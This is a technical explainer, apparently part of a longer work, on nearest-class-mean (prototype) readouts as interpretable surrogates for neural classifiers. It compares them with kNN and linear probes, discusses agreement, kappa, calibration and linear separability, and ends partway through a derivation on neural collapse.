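# Nearest-Prototype Readouts as an Interpretable Account of Neural Classifiers

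## What does it mean for a prototype readout to reproduce a network's predictions?

A neural classifier is a trained network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, sentences or the rows of a table, into a fixed set of classes. Many layers of arithmetic turn the input into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and a short final stage turns that vector into a class. In many networks, a much simpler rule can replace the final stage and give nearly the same answers. The rule averages the vectors of each class and assigns a new input to the class whose average is nearest to the input's vector. The averages are called prototypes, class means or centroids, and the rule is called a nearest-prototype readout. It appeals to people who study the inner workings of networks because it is easy to follow and requires computing only one distance per class. There are several ways to measure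 how closely its answers match the network's, and a rule can do well on some of them but not others.

### Representations, heads and readouts

*Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) divides a classifier into a feature extraction network and a classification network. The first part maps an input $x$ to a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, the representation. Researchers can take the activations at any layer as the representation, so they have to say which layer a claim is about. The second part, the native head, produces the network's actual predictions. It is usually a single linear layer, which computes a score $w_c \cdot h + b_c$ for each class $c$ from fitted weights. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. Some heads are larger. The head of TabICLv2, a network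 for tabular data analyzed in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), has its own hidden layer.

A readout is any rule that turns a representation into a predicted class, such as the native head. Three other readouts recur in this literature, and all of them require a set of labelled examples with representations $h_i$ and classes $y_i$.

The prototype readout averages the representations of each class and picks the class with the nearest average, where $N_c$ is the number of labelled examples in class $c$:

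$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$$

The kNN readout (for "k nearest neighbours") finds the set $S_k(h)$ of the $k$ labelled examples closest to $h$ and takes a vote among them:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \#\{\, i \in S_k(h) : y_i = c \,\}$$

The linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the representations while the network itself stays frozen:

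$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; (v_c \cdot h + a_c)$$

The probe has the same form as an ordinary linear head, but its weights $v_c$ and $a_c$ are fitted after the network is trained, without changing the layers beneath. An ordinary head's weights are trained together with those layers.

For example, a network might have two-dimensional representations and two classes. The labelled examples of class A are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 1), and those of class B are at (4, 2), (7, 2) and (7, 5), with mean (6, 3). A new input has the representation (3, 2). Its squared distance is 2² + 1² = 5 to A's mean and 3² + 1² = 10 to B's, so the prototype readout assigns it to A. The kNN readout with k = 1 assigns it to B, because the closest example is B's point at (4, 2). With k = 3, the next two neighbours are both from A, so A wins the vote two to one. The linear probe's answer depends on the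 fitting procedure, since many lines separate these six points.

### What "parameter-free" means

Biloš and colleagues call the prototype readout parameter-free, and the word needs some care. It means that no optimiser fits any weights. It does not mean that the rule has no numbers in it, or that it works without labels. With C classes and d dimensions the rule stores C × d numbers, all of them computed from labelled data. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048-dimensional representations, and the standard ImageNet task has 1,000 classes, so the prototypes come to 2,048,000 numbers. A linear head for the same task has exactly as many weights, plus 1,000 offsets. Anyone who hopes that the prototype readout is a smaller object than the head it replaces will be disappointed. (The kNN readout is parameter-free in the same sense and far bulkier: it keeps every example, which for ImageNet's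 1.28 million training images means some 2.6 billion numbers.)

A class mean is computed directly from the examples, with no loss function, learning rate or stopping point, so two people with the same examples will compute the same mean. A linear probe is much more flexible. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, point out that a linear readout can fit even arbitrary labels as long as the data remain separable, whereas class means computed from shuffled labels classify at about chance level. So when class means classify well, it is almost entirely because of how the representations are arranged, not because of the readout.

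The researcher still has to choose the layer, the labelled examples and the distance. Avidan and colleagues use a slightly different rule from the one above, scaling each mean to unit length and scoring an input by its dot product with the result. In TabICLv2 the choice of distance barely matters. Biloš and colleagues got accuracies within about 0.002 of each other from straight-line distance and from cosine distance, which compares only directions. Elsewhere the choice has mattered a good deal, as the next paragraphs will show. "Parameter-free" describes only the readout, since the layers beneath it contain millions of fitted weights that separate the classes.

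### Where the method comes from

Classifying by the nearest prototype is older than modern deep learning. Saralajew and colleagues trace one branch to learning vector quantization, introduced by Teuvo Kohonen in 1988, in which training moves labelled prototypes until they classify well. Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues brought the plain class mean to large-scale image recognition in *Distance-Based Image Classification* (2013). Image collections keep growing, and retraining a classifier for every new category takes a lot of computation, whereas adding a category with class means requires computing only one average. On 1.2 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, the rule did better than kNN, which surprised the researchers, and about as well as the linear classifiers that then led the field. However, their vectors were hand-designed image descriptors rather than network activations, and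 they fitted the distance measure to the data, so their version was not parameter-free.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes and compared them to thermometers that take readings at many points of a network without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost without interruption from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent after the last block, although the training objective does not require the intermediate layers to make classes linearly separable.

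A year later, *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used class means to train the network itself. The goal was a classifier that could recognize a new class from one or five examples. Each training step picks some classes at random, averages the representations of a few "support" examples per class, and classifies other "query" examples by their distance to those averages. It then adjusts the layers so that queries fall closer to the average of their own class than to the others. Here the choice of distance did matter, and squared straight-line distance worked substantially better than cosine distance.

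In a prototypical network, the nearest-mean rule is the network's own head, and the layers below it are trained to suit it. Saralajew and colleagues propose a final layer whose prototypes are themselves trainable weights, adjusted along with the layers below. In both designs the prototype rule matches the network's predictions perfectly because it produces them, so the match is not a discovery. An ordinary network is trained with an ordinary head and isn't designed to group each class around its mean. If a rule based on class means, applied after training, still reproduces its predictions, that is a finding about the network that needs explaining.

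### Testing on examples that the means have not used

A fair test uses one set of examples to compute the means and another to evaluate the readout. With k = 1, a kNN readout tested on the examples it stores would score 100 per cent on any data, because each example's nearest neighbour is itself. Class means have a milder form of this problem, since every example pulls its own class mean towards itself. In the small case above, A's point at (1, 3) lies at a distance of 2 from A's mean. Without that point, the mean of the other two is (1, 0), at a distance of 3. In general, leaving an example out multiplies its distance to its class mean by $N_c/(N_c-1)$. The increase is 50 per cent for a class of three examples, and less than 0.1 per cent for the roughly 1,300 images of an ImageNet class.

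Avidan and colleagues leave each example out of its class mean when they classify it, and they note that this hardly changes the result for large classes. Holding out data matters much more for a linear probe, because a probe with enough dimensions can memorise its training labels. Alain and Bengio therefore preferred to track the probe's error on validation data.

TabICLv2 also has to be tested on query rows because of how it uses labels. The network receives a whole table at once, made up of labeled "context" rows and unlabeled "query" rows, and predicts the missing labels without retraining. It mixes the context labels into the representations before its last twelve blocks, so a test on context rows would partly recover labels the network had just received. Biloš and colleagues split each real dataset 80 to 20, computed the means from the context rows and scored only the query rows.

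### Accuracy and agreement

A prototype readout reproduces a network's predictions to the extent that it agrees with the native head. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the two give the same class, right or wrong. Good accuracy, the share of inputs on which the readout gives the true class, does not guarantee good agreement.

Suppose that ten inputs belong to two classes, five to each, and that the native head misclassifies one input from each class. One readout misclassifies the same two inputs. Another also misclassifies one input from each class, but a different two. The head and both readouts are 80 per cent accurate, overall and within each class. However, the first readout agrees with the head on all ten inputs and the second on only six, so the second is a poor description of the network even though its accuracy is the same.

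Across 49 datasets, Biloš and colleagues measured an average accuracy for TabICLv2 of 86.4 per cent with the native head, 85.4 with the prototype readout, 85.6 with kNN and 85.9 with a freshly fitted linear head. Given only the first two figures, agreement between the head and the prototype readout could be anywhere from 71.8 per cent (if they never erred together) to 99 per cent. The measured agreement was 92.2 per cent, so the two disagree on almost 8 per cent of inputs even though their accuracies differ by only one point. The prototype readout must therefore be right on some inputs that the head gets wrong.

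The prototype readout matched TabICLv2's predictions on an average of 92.2 per cent of inputs. Biloš and colleagues report that TabPFNv2, a competing network with a different architecture, matched them slightly more often, on 93.4 per cent, even though the readout works from TabICLv2's own representations. Much of the agreement between any two good classifiers comes from both being right, and only the remainder can distinguish a faithful description of one network from a competent classifier of the same data. Agreement also varied by dataset, and in a separate run on six larger datasets it ranged from 84 per cent on one about red wine to over 99 per cent on one about cars.

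Similar per-class accuracies are stronger evidence than similar overall accuracy, but weaker than agreement on individual inputs. Avidan and colleagues compared prototype readouts with trained linear readouts and found that, in vision networks, their per-class accuracies correlated at 0.87 on average. The two readouts evidently tend to do worse on the same classes, but they could still misclassify different images within each class.

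### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement flatters a readout when one class dominates. In one of the 49 datasets 93 per cent of the examples belong to a single class. A rule that ignored its input and always answered with that class would agree with any accurate network on roughly nine inputs in ten. Cohen's kappa, for which *LAION-C* (2025) gives the standard formula, removes this advantage:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

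Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each of the two rules kept its own proportions of answers but assigned them to inputs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The rule that always gives the majority class scores exactly 0, however often it agrees with the network. In the ten-input case $p_e$ is 0.5, so the faithful readout has a kappa of 1 and the other has a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Biloš and colleagues count a rule as a faithful surrogate, meaning a simple rule that describes the network's input-output behaviour, only if its kappa is at least 0.8. They report that the prototype readout of TabICLv2 meets this threshold on average.

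*Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses the same kappa formula to measure error consistency, the extent to which two classifiers are right or wrong on the same inputs. If one classifier labels a cat as a dog and the other labels it as a fox, their errors are consistent in this sense even though their predictions disagree. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that error consistency cannot be high when the classifiers' accuracies are far apart, and that it is undefined when neither classifier makes a mistake.

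### Matching the class without matching the confidence

A full description of a network's output would also reproduce the probability it gives each class. Snell and colleagues turn distances into probabilities by applying softmax to the negative squared distances. In the small example, where the squared distances are 5 and 10, this gives class A a probability of 99.3 per cent. If every coordinate shrinks tenfold, the squared distances become 0.05 and 0.10, and the answer is still A, but its probability drops to 51.2 per cent. Rescaling the representation therefore changes the confidence without changing which mean is nearest. Training sets the scale in a prototypical network, but nothing sets it when somebody adds the readout afterwards.

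Expected calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence differs from its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. A classifier scores zero if its 70-per-cent predictions are right 70 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level. Using 15 bins, Biloš and colleagues found an error of 0.042 for TabICLv2's native head, 0.115 for kNN and 0.463 for the prototype readout. Most of the prototype readout's error must be underconfidence, because it is right 85.4 per cent of the time and so overconfidence could account for at most 0.146.

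The prototype probabilities still have some use. Biloš and colleagues also required a rule's probabilities to correlate with the network's at 0.85 or better and its accuracy to be within three points of the network's, and the prototype readout met both conditions on 43 of the 49 datasets. Because correlation ignores scale, the readout can pass that test and still fail on calibration. Fitting a single scale factor for the distances might repair much of the gap, but it would add a parameter to the readout.

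## How do prototype, nearest-neighbour and linear readouts differ?

When a network separates its classes well, the prototype, kNN and linear readouts agree on most inputs. They differ only for certain arrangements of points, and small two-dimensional examples show most of these differences. We start with some algebra, which shows that the prototype readout is itself a linear classifier.

### The prototype readout as a linear classifier

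The squared distance from a representation $h$ to a class mean $\mu_c$ expands to

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_c\cdot h + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which distance is smallest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 leaves a score, and the class with the nearest mean is the one with the highest score:

$$s_c(h) = \mu_c\cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

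This has the same form as a linear head's score, with the class mean as the weight vector and minus half its squared length as the bias. Snell and colleagues give the same expansion with both terms doubled, which doesn't change the predicted class. In the earlier example, with means at (1, 1) and (6, 3), the input (3, 2) scores 5 − 1 = 4 for the first class and 24 − 22.5 = 1.5 for the second.

Two classes A and B tie where their scores are equal, which is the set of points satisfying

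$$(\mu_A-\mu_B)\cdot\left(h-\frac{\mu_A+\mu_B}{2}\right)=0$$

With two classes, the prototype readout's boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the class means, a flat boundary that passes through their midpoint at right angles to the line joining them. A linear probe can put its flat boundary anywhere. Any such boundary is the perpendicular bisector of some pair of points, so the prototype readout is restricted mainly by having to use the class means as its two points, rather than by assigning inputs to the nearer point.

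The best linear classifier for a set of examples is at least as accurate on them as the prototype readout. So if the prototype readout classifies every example correctly, the classes are linearly separable. The prototype readout can still misclassify examples from linearly separable classes, as the two parallel lines below show.

With k = 1, the kNN readout treats every stored example as a separate prototype. Its boundary is made of pieces of the perpendicular bisectors between nearby examples of different classes, so it can fit a class of almost any shape. If each class has only one labelled example, that example is also the class mean, so the kNN and class-mean readouts are identical.

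### Straight-line distance, cosine and dot product

Some researchers score a class by the plain dot product $\mu_c\cdot h$, and others by the cosine of the angle between $\mu_c$ and $h$, which is the dot product divided by both lengths. Since the length of $h$ is the same for every class, the cosine rule picks the same class as the dot product with unit-length means, which is the rule that Avidan and colleagues use. Both rules give linear boundaries that pass through the origin, because neither has a bias term. The plain dot product also favours classes with long means, because it subtracts nothing to compensate for their length. If all the means are equally long, both rules pick the same class as the Euclidean nearest-mean rule.

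They can disagree even on simple data. For the input (3, 2) in the same example, the dot products with the two means are 5 and 24, and the cosines are 0.981 and 0.992, so the dot-product and cosine rules both choose the second class instead of the first.

The cosine and dot-product rules also depend on where the origin is. Adding the same vector to every representation leaves straight-line distances unchanged but changes the angles, so subtracting the overall average first may change the cosine rule's answers.

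Squared straight-line distance also suits the mean because the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples. Snell and colleagues note that the mean minimises the total distance for a family of distances called Bregman divergences, which does not include cosine distance. They conjecture that this is the main reason cosine distance did worse in their few-shot experiments.

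### Two parallel lines

Suppose class A consists of the points (t, t+1) and class B of the points (t, t−1), with t running from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5. Each class has 21 points on a diagonal line, and the line y = x separates the two classes completely.

The class means are (5, 6) and (5, 4), and their perpendicular bisector is the horizontal line y = 5. A point of class A falls on the wrong side when t + 1 is less than 5, which happens for the eight values of t from 0 to 3.5. Class B also has eight errors, for t from 6.5 to 10. The points (4, 5) and (6, 5) lie exactly on the boundary. The prototype readout gets 24 points right, 16 wrong and ties on 2, although a straight line separates the classes perfectly. Leaving each point out of its own class mean turns both ties into errors, for a total of 18.

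The 1-NN readout makes no errors, even when it leaves out the point it is classifying. Each point has a neighbour of its own class at a distance of 0.71, and the nearest point of the other class is at least 1.41 away.

That success depends on how densely the examples cover the lines. If only the points at t = 0, 5 and 10 remain, each point's nearest neighbour in its own class is 7.07 away and its nearest neighbour in the other class is 2 away, so leave-one-out 1-NN misclassifies all six points. The class means are unchanged, and the line y = x still separates the classes.

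The prototype readout fails here because the classes vary so much in the direction that separates their means. The means differ only in height. Each is 1 unit from the boundary, while the heights within a class have a standard deviation of about 3. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, call this signal–noise overlap, and they show that it limits the prototype rule however many examples go into the means. For Gaussian classes the limiting error is

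$$\text{error} = H\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma_\parallel}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the means, $\sigma_\parallel$ is the standard deviation of the class along the line joining them, and $H(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$. A linear probe can avoid the problem by tilting its boundary, because its fitting procedure uses the individual examples as well as their averages.

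### When the nearest mean is the best rule

Suppose each class $c$ follows a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_c$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The density of class $c$ at $h$ is then proportional to $\exp(-\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. If the classes are also equally common, the most probable class is the one with the nearest mean, and no other rule has a lower error rate. If class $c$ has frequency $\pi_c$, the best rule picks the class that minimises $\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 - 2\sigma^2\log\pi_c$, which moves the boundary towards the mean of the rarer class.

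Real classes are rarely round. If they share an elongated shape, described by a within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best rule for equally common classes replaces straight-line distance with Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(h,\mu_c)^2=(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to differences in directions where the classes vary a lot. *Distance Metric Learning for Kernel Machines* (2012) explains that this kind of distance equals straight-line distance after a linear transformation of the data. Here the transformation is whitening by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance the classes share, and it makes the classes round. Assigning whitened inputs to the nearest whitened mean is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Its boundaries are still flat, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$ and bias $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. If each class has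 its own covariance, the terms quadratic in $h$ no longer cancel, and the boundaries curve.

LDA solves the problem of the parallel lines. The points of each class vary only along the diagonal, with a variance of 18.3, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal entries. The boundary is then almost exactly y = x, and all 42 points are on the correct side.

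Like the prototype readout, LDA is parameter-free, but it needs many more examples. For a 2,048-dimensional representation, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse unless there are more examples than dimensions. Mensink and colleagues instead fitted the linear transformation by optimisation. *A Tutorial on Distance Metric Learning* (2018) describes their method as a way to improve a rule that otherwise performs poorly on data not grouped around the class means.

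Subtracting x from y also corrects the prototype readout's errors on the parallel lines. This transformation moves class A to (t, 1) and class B to (t, −1), so the means become (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the readout gets all 42 points right instead of 24. The transformation is linear and reversible, and *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such transformations leave linear separability unchanged. A perfectly fitted linear probe would therefore do equally well before and after.

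Inserting an invertible matrix after a network's representation, and its inverse at the start of the linear head, leaves every prediction unchanged. But it can change the distances between representations, and so how often the head agrees with the prototype readout. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore differ widely in how well their class means reproduce those predictions.

For this reason, a match with class means carries information that a match with a linear probe does not. Biloš and colleagues make this argument for TabICLv2, preferring the prototype readout to a slightly more accurate linear head because it reveals the geometry of the representation and not just its separability. They are right, but a match does not show that the classes form tight clusters. In the transformed example, each class is still 10 units long and only 2 units from the other. The prototype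 readout succeeds because none of that length lies along the line joining the means. Avidan and colleagues' measurements suggest that real networks can also have widely spread classes whose means still classify accurately.

### Classes with several clusters

In the XOR layout, class A occupies two opposite corners of a square, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B occupies the other two, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both class means are at (0.5, 0.5), so the prototype readout ties on every input. A linear probe also fails, because no straight line can classify more than three of the four corners correctly. If several examples are clustered tightly around each corner, the kNN readout classifies them all correctly, because each example's nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

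Giving each class two prototypes, one per corner, would also work. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) develops this idea by representing each class as a set of clusters and inferring the number of clusters from the data. The method therefore lies between using one prototype per class and using one per example.

*Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) notes that adding a dimension makes the XOR layout linearly separable. The third coordinate can be the product of the first two, which is 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other corners. The prototype readout still gets only three corners right, because its boundary is where the third coordinate equals 0.25, which puts (0, 0, 0) on class B's side. If the square is centred on the origin, with corners at ±1, the product is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and the prototype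 readout gets all four right. A reversible linear map and a shift connect the two versions, so this is another change that preserves linear separability but alters the accuracy of the class means.

### Averaging in high dimensions

The prototype readout has a large advantage over the kNN readout in high-dimensional noise, although kNN has so far looked like the safer choice given enough examples. Consider two equally common classes in 1,000 dimensions, with means 6 units apart and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

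If the means are known exactly, noise affects the error rate only along the line joining them, which is one of 1,000 dimensions. The boundary is 3 standard deviations from each mean, so the error rate is $H(3)$ = 0.00135, or about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that the rule compares the input with one stored example per class instead. Let the input be $h=\mu_A+\varepsilon$ and the stored examples $a=\mu_A+\varepsilon_A$ and $b=\mu_B+\varepsilon_B$, and write $\Delta$ for $\mu_A-\mu_B$. The rule is right when $h$ is further from $b$ than from $a$, that is, when this difference is positive:

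$$\lVert h-b\rVert^2-\lVert h-a\rVert^2=\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+2\Delta\cdot(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_B)+\lVert\varepsilon_B\rVert^2-\lVert\varepsilon_A\rVert^2-2\varepsilon\cdot(\varepsilon_B-\varepsilon_A)$$

The average of the difference is $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ = 36. Its variance has three parts, which simply add up because the terms are uncorrelated:

- The term containing $\Delta$ contributes 8 × 36 = 288.
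- The two squared lengths contribute 4 × 1,000 = 4,000.
- The last term contributes 8 × 1,000 = 8,000.

The squared distance is typically 2,000 to the example of the correct class and 2,036 to the other, a difference of 36. The variance of this difference totals 12,288, so its standard deviation is about 111, and random variation often reverses its sign. With so many dimensions the difference is close to Gaussian, so the error rate is about $H(36/111)$, or 37 per cent.

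Averaging removes most of this variation. If each class mean comes from $m$ examples in $d$ dimensions, the variance becomes

$$4\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\left(1+\frac{1}{m}\right)+\frac{8d}{m}+\frac{4d}{m^2}$$

The error rate falls to about 13 per cent with 10 examples per class and 0.8 per cent with 100, and it approaches 0.1 per cent as $m$ grows. *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, Kishida's student review of the theory by Sorscher and colleagues, distinguishes a few-shot regime, in which noise in the estimated means dominates, from a many-shot regime, in which the remaining errors come from the spread of the test inputs. In this example the two sources are equal at about 57 examples per class. *When predict can also explain* (2024) applies the same theory to representations with irrelevant noisy dimensions and finds that the noise variance the prototype rule can tolerate grows with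 the square root of the number of examples averaged.

Storing more examples also improves the 1-NN readout, but slowly. According to Sorscher and colleagues, the number of examples per class it needs to overtake the prototype rule grows exponentially with the dimension of the classes. For ResNet-50 image representations, they estimate this number at about $\exp(D/10)$ for $D$ dimensions, which is 7 examples at 20 dimensions and 55 at 40. Dimension here means the number of directions in which a class varies, which is usually much smaller than the number of entries in the vector.

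### Why separability is weak evidence

A linear probe that perfectly separates its examples may seem to show that the network has organised them by class. With enough dimensions, however, a linear boundary can separate almost any labelling. Thomas Cover proved a theorem in 1965 that gives the exact count. It applies to $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in general position, meaning that every subset of $d$ or fewer points is linearly independent. Of the $2^N$ ways to divide the points into two classes, the number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

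$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof of the formula by adding the points one at a time. A separable division of the first $N$ points gives rise to two divisions of $N+1$ points if one of its separating boundaries passes through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly one way or the other puts the point in either class. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so $C(N,d-1)$ of the divisions give rise to two. Therefore $C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1)$, and repeating this step gives the formula.

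A linear boundary that need not pass through the origin is equivalent to one that does in a space with one more dimension. A line can therefore divide four points in the plane, no three of them on a line, into two classes in $C(4,3) = 14$ of the 16 possible ways. When the points are the corners of a square, the two divisions a line cannot produce are the XOR layout and the same layout with the classes swapped.

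Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, describe how the fraction of two-class labellings of $N$ points that a linear boundary can separate changes with $N$. The fraction is 1 when there are no more points than dimensions and exactly one half when there are twice as many. In high dimensions, it drops very steeply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around that point. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions and the offset adds one, so a linear boundary can separate any two-class labelling of 2,049 images in general position, and half of all labellings of 4,098. Perfect separation of two thousand images is therefore no evidence about how the network arranges classes, whereas perfect separation of a million would be strong evidence, because almost no random labelling of that many points is separable.

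The theorem assumes that points are in general position, which is not true of points that lie in a low-dimensional part of the space. Häberle and Bölcskei note that fewer divisions of such points are separable. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) extends the counting to this kind of data. Activations often occupy far fewer dimensions than the vector has, so judging by the vector's number of dimensions may overstate how easily a probe can fit noise.

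Prototype readouts can also fit random labels, though less well, when they classify the same points used to compute the prototypes. Suppose $N$ points of Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions receive random labels, half in each class. A calculation like the one for stored examples gives an error rate of about $H(\sqrt{d/N})$. When $N = d$, the rule reproduces about 84 per cent of the random labels.

### Control tasks

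Testing on held-out examples exposes a probe that has memorised random labels for individual points. It can miss memorisation when the same items appear in both the training and test sets, as words do in text. For example, a probe might learn to detect the word "dog" in a representation and label it a noun. It would then do well on new sentences even if the network does not represent nouns as a category.

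Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task that a probe can learn only by memorising each word's label. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task, and the word kept that label in every sentence. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

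On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and reached 71.2 per cent on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network probe reached 97.3 per cent on the real task but 92.8 per cent on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The linear probe had more capacity than it needed, since restricting its weight matrix to rank 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised selectivity to 33.0.

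The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, at 96.6 per cent, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it, rather than because that layer represents grammar better.

Control tasks rest on the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, and the objection seems sound to the extent that the labels depend on word identity, which the representation may well encode. The paper tested a probe that scored 74.5 per cent on a random-label task, less than 20 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic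 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can transmit the labels given the representations, so a probe that needs a lot of memorisation scores worse even if its accuracy is high.

Researchers still use control tasks, but now adapt them to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a ranking measure where chance is 0.5.

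The same controls can be run on class means. Class means leave much less room for memorisation because each class has only one vector, however many words it contains, but a few very frequent words could still dominate that vector.

### What each result implies

The table assumes that the readout faces held-out examples and, where items recur, a suitable control.

| Readout | What success implies | What failure implies |
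|---|---|---|
| Prototype | A linear boundary works, and the perpendicular bisectors of the class means are good enough. The classes need not be tight clusters. | The classes spread too far along the lines joining their means, form several clusters, or have too few examples for accurate means. They may still be linearly separable. |
| LDA | A linear boundary works once the rule allows for the shared shape of the classes. | The classes differ in shape, form several clusters, or have too few examples for an accurate covariance. They may still be linearly separable. |
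| kNN | Most inputs have neighbours of their own class. The classes can have any shape and need not be linearly separable. | The stored examples are too sparse or too noisy, or the classes overlap. The classes may still be linearly separable, and their means may still work. |
| Linear probe | Some linear boundary works. The distances between examples and class means can be almost anything. | No linear boundary works well, or the probe had too few examples to find one. kNN may still work. |

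## Why do trained classifiers come to follow the nearest class mean?

After long training, the head of an image classifier often gives nearly the same answers as the prototype readout, although the usual training objective does not include class means. The main explanation is neural collapse, a pattern in last-layer representations. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports this pattern in many networks.

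### The four properties of neural collapse

People often keep training a network after it classifies every training image correctly. The loss is still above zero because the network can put more probability on the right classes, so the weights keep changing. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training and measured what happens to the representations during it.

They trained three standard kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets. The easiest was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the hardest was a sample of ImageNet with 600 images per class. Every class in a dataset had the same number of training images. The loss was cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability, plus weight decay, a small penalty on the squares of the weights. Training ran for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and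 350 on the other datasets. They tried 10 to 25 learning rates for each combination of network and dataset, training 480 networks in total, and kept the one with the lowest final test error in each combination.

Let $\mu_G$ be the average of all the training representations and $m_c=\mu_c-\mu_G$ the centred mean of class $c$. As training continues, four things happen:

1. The within-class spread vanishes. If $\Sigma_W$ is the average of $(h_i-\mu_{y_i})(h_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top$ over the training examples, then $\Sigma_W\to 0$.
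2. The centred means approach equal lengths and equal angles. For any two classes, $\lVert m_c\rVert-\lVert m_{c'}\rVert\to 0$ and $\cos(m_c,m_{c'})\to -\tfrac{1}{C-1}$.
3. The head's weights line up with the centred means. If $W$ has the weight vectors $w_c$ as its rows and $M$ has the $m_c$ as its columns, then $W^\top/\lVert W\rVert_F - M/\lVert M\rVert_F\to 0$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
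4. The head comes to pick the nearest class mean: $\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h+b_c)\to\arg\min_c\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$.

The angle in the second property is the largest that can separate every pair of $C$ vectors of equal length. When classes are equally large, their centred means add up to zero. If these means all have length $r$ and every pair has cosine $q$, the squared length of their sum is $Cr^2+C(C-1)r^2q$, and setting this to zero gives $q=-1/(C-1)$. Two means point in opposite directions, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The angle is 96.4 degrees with ten classes and just over 90 degrees with a thousand. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

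To test the last property, Papyan and colleagues computed the class means from the training images and counted the test images on which the nearest class mean and the head gave different classes. This number fell towards zero as training continued. The two rules must also agree on some images that the head gets wrong. VGG's final accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 63.85 per cent, so it misclassified about 36 per cent of the test images. If the nearest class mean disagreed with the head on 5 per cent of the test images, both would still give the same wrong class on at least 31 per cent of the test images.

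### From aligned weights to identical answers

The agreement follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose that the centred means all have the same length $r$, that the head's weights are proportional to them, so that $w_c=\alpha m_c$ with $\alpha>0$, and that the biases are $b_c=\beta-\alpha\,m_c\cdot\mu_G$ for some constant $\beta$. The head's score for class $c$ is then

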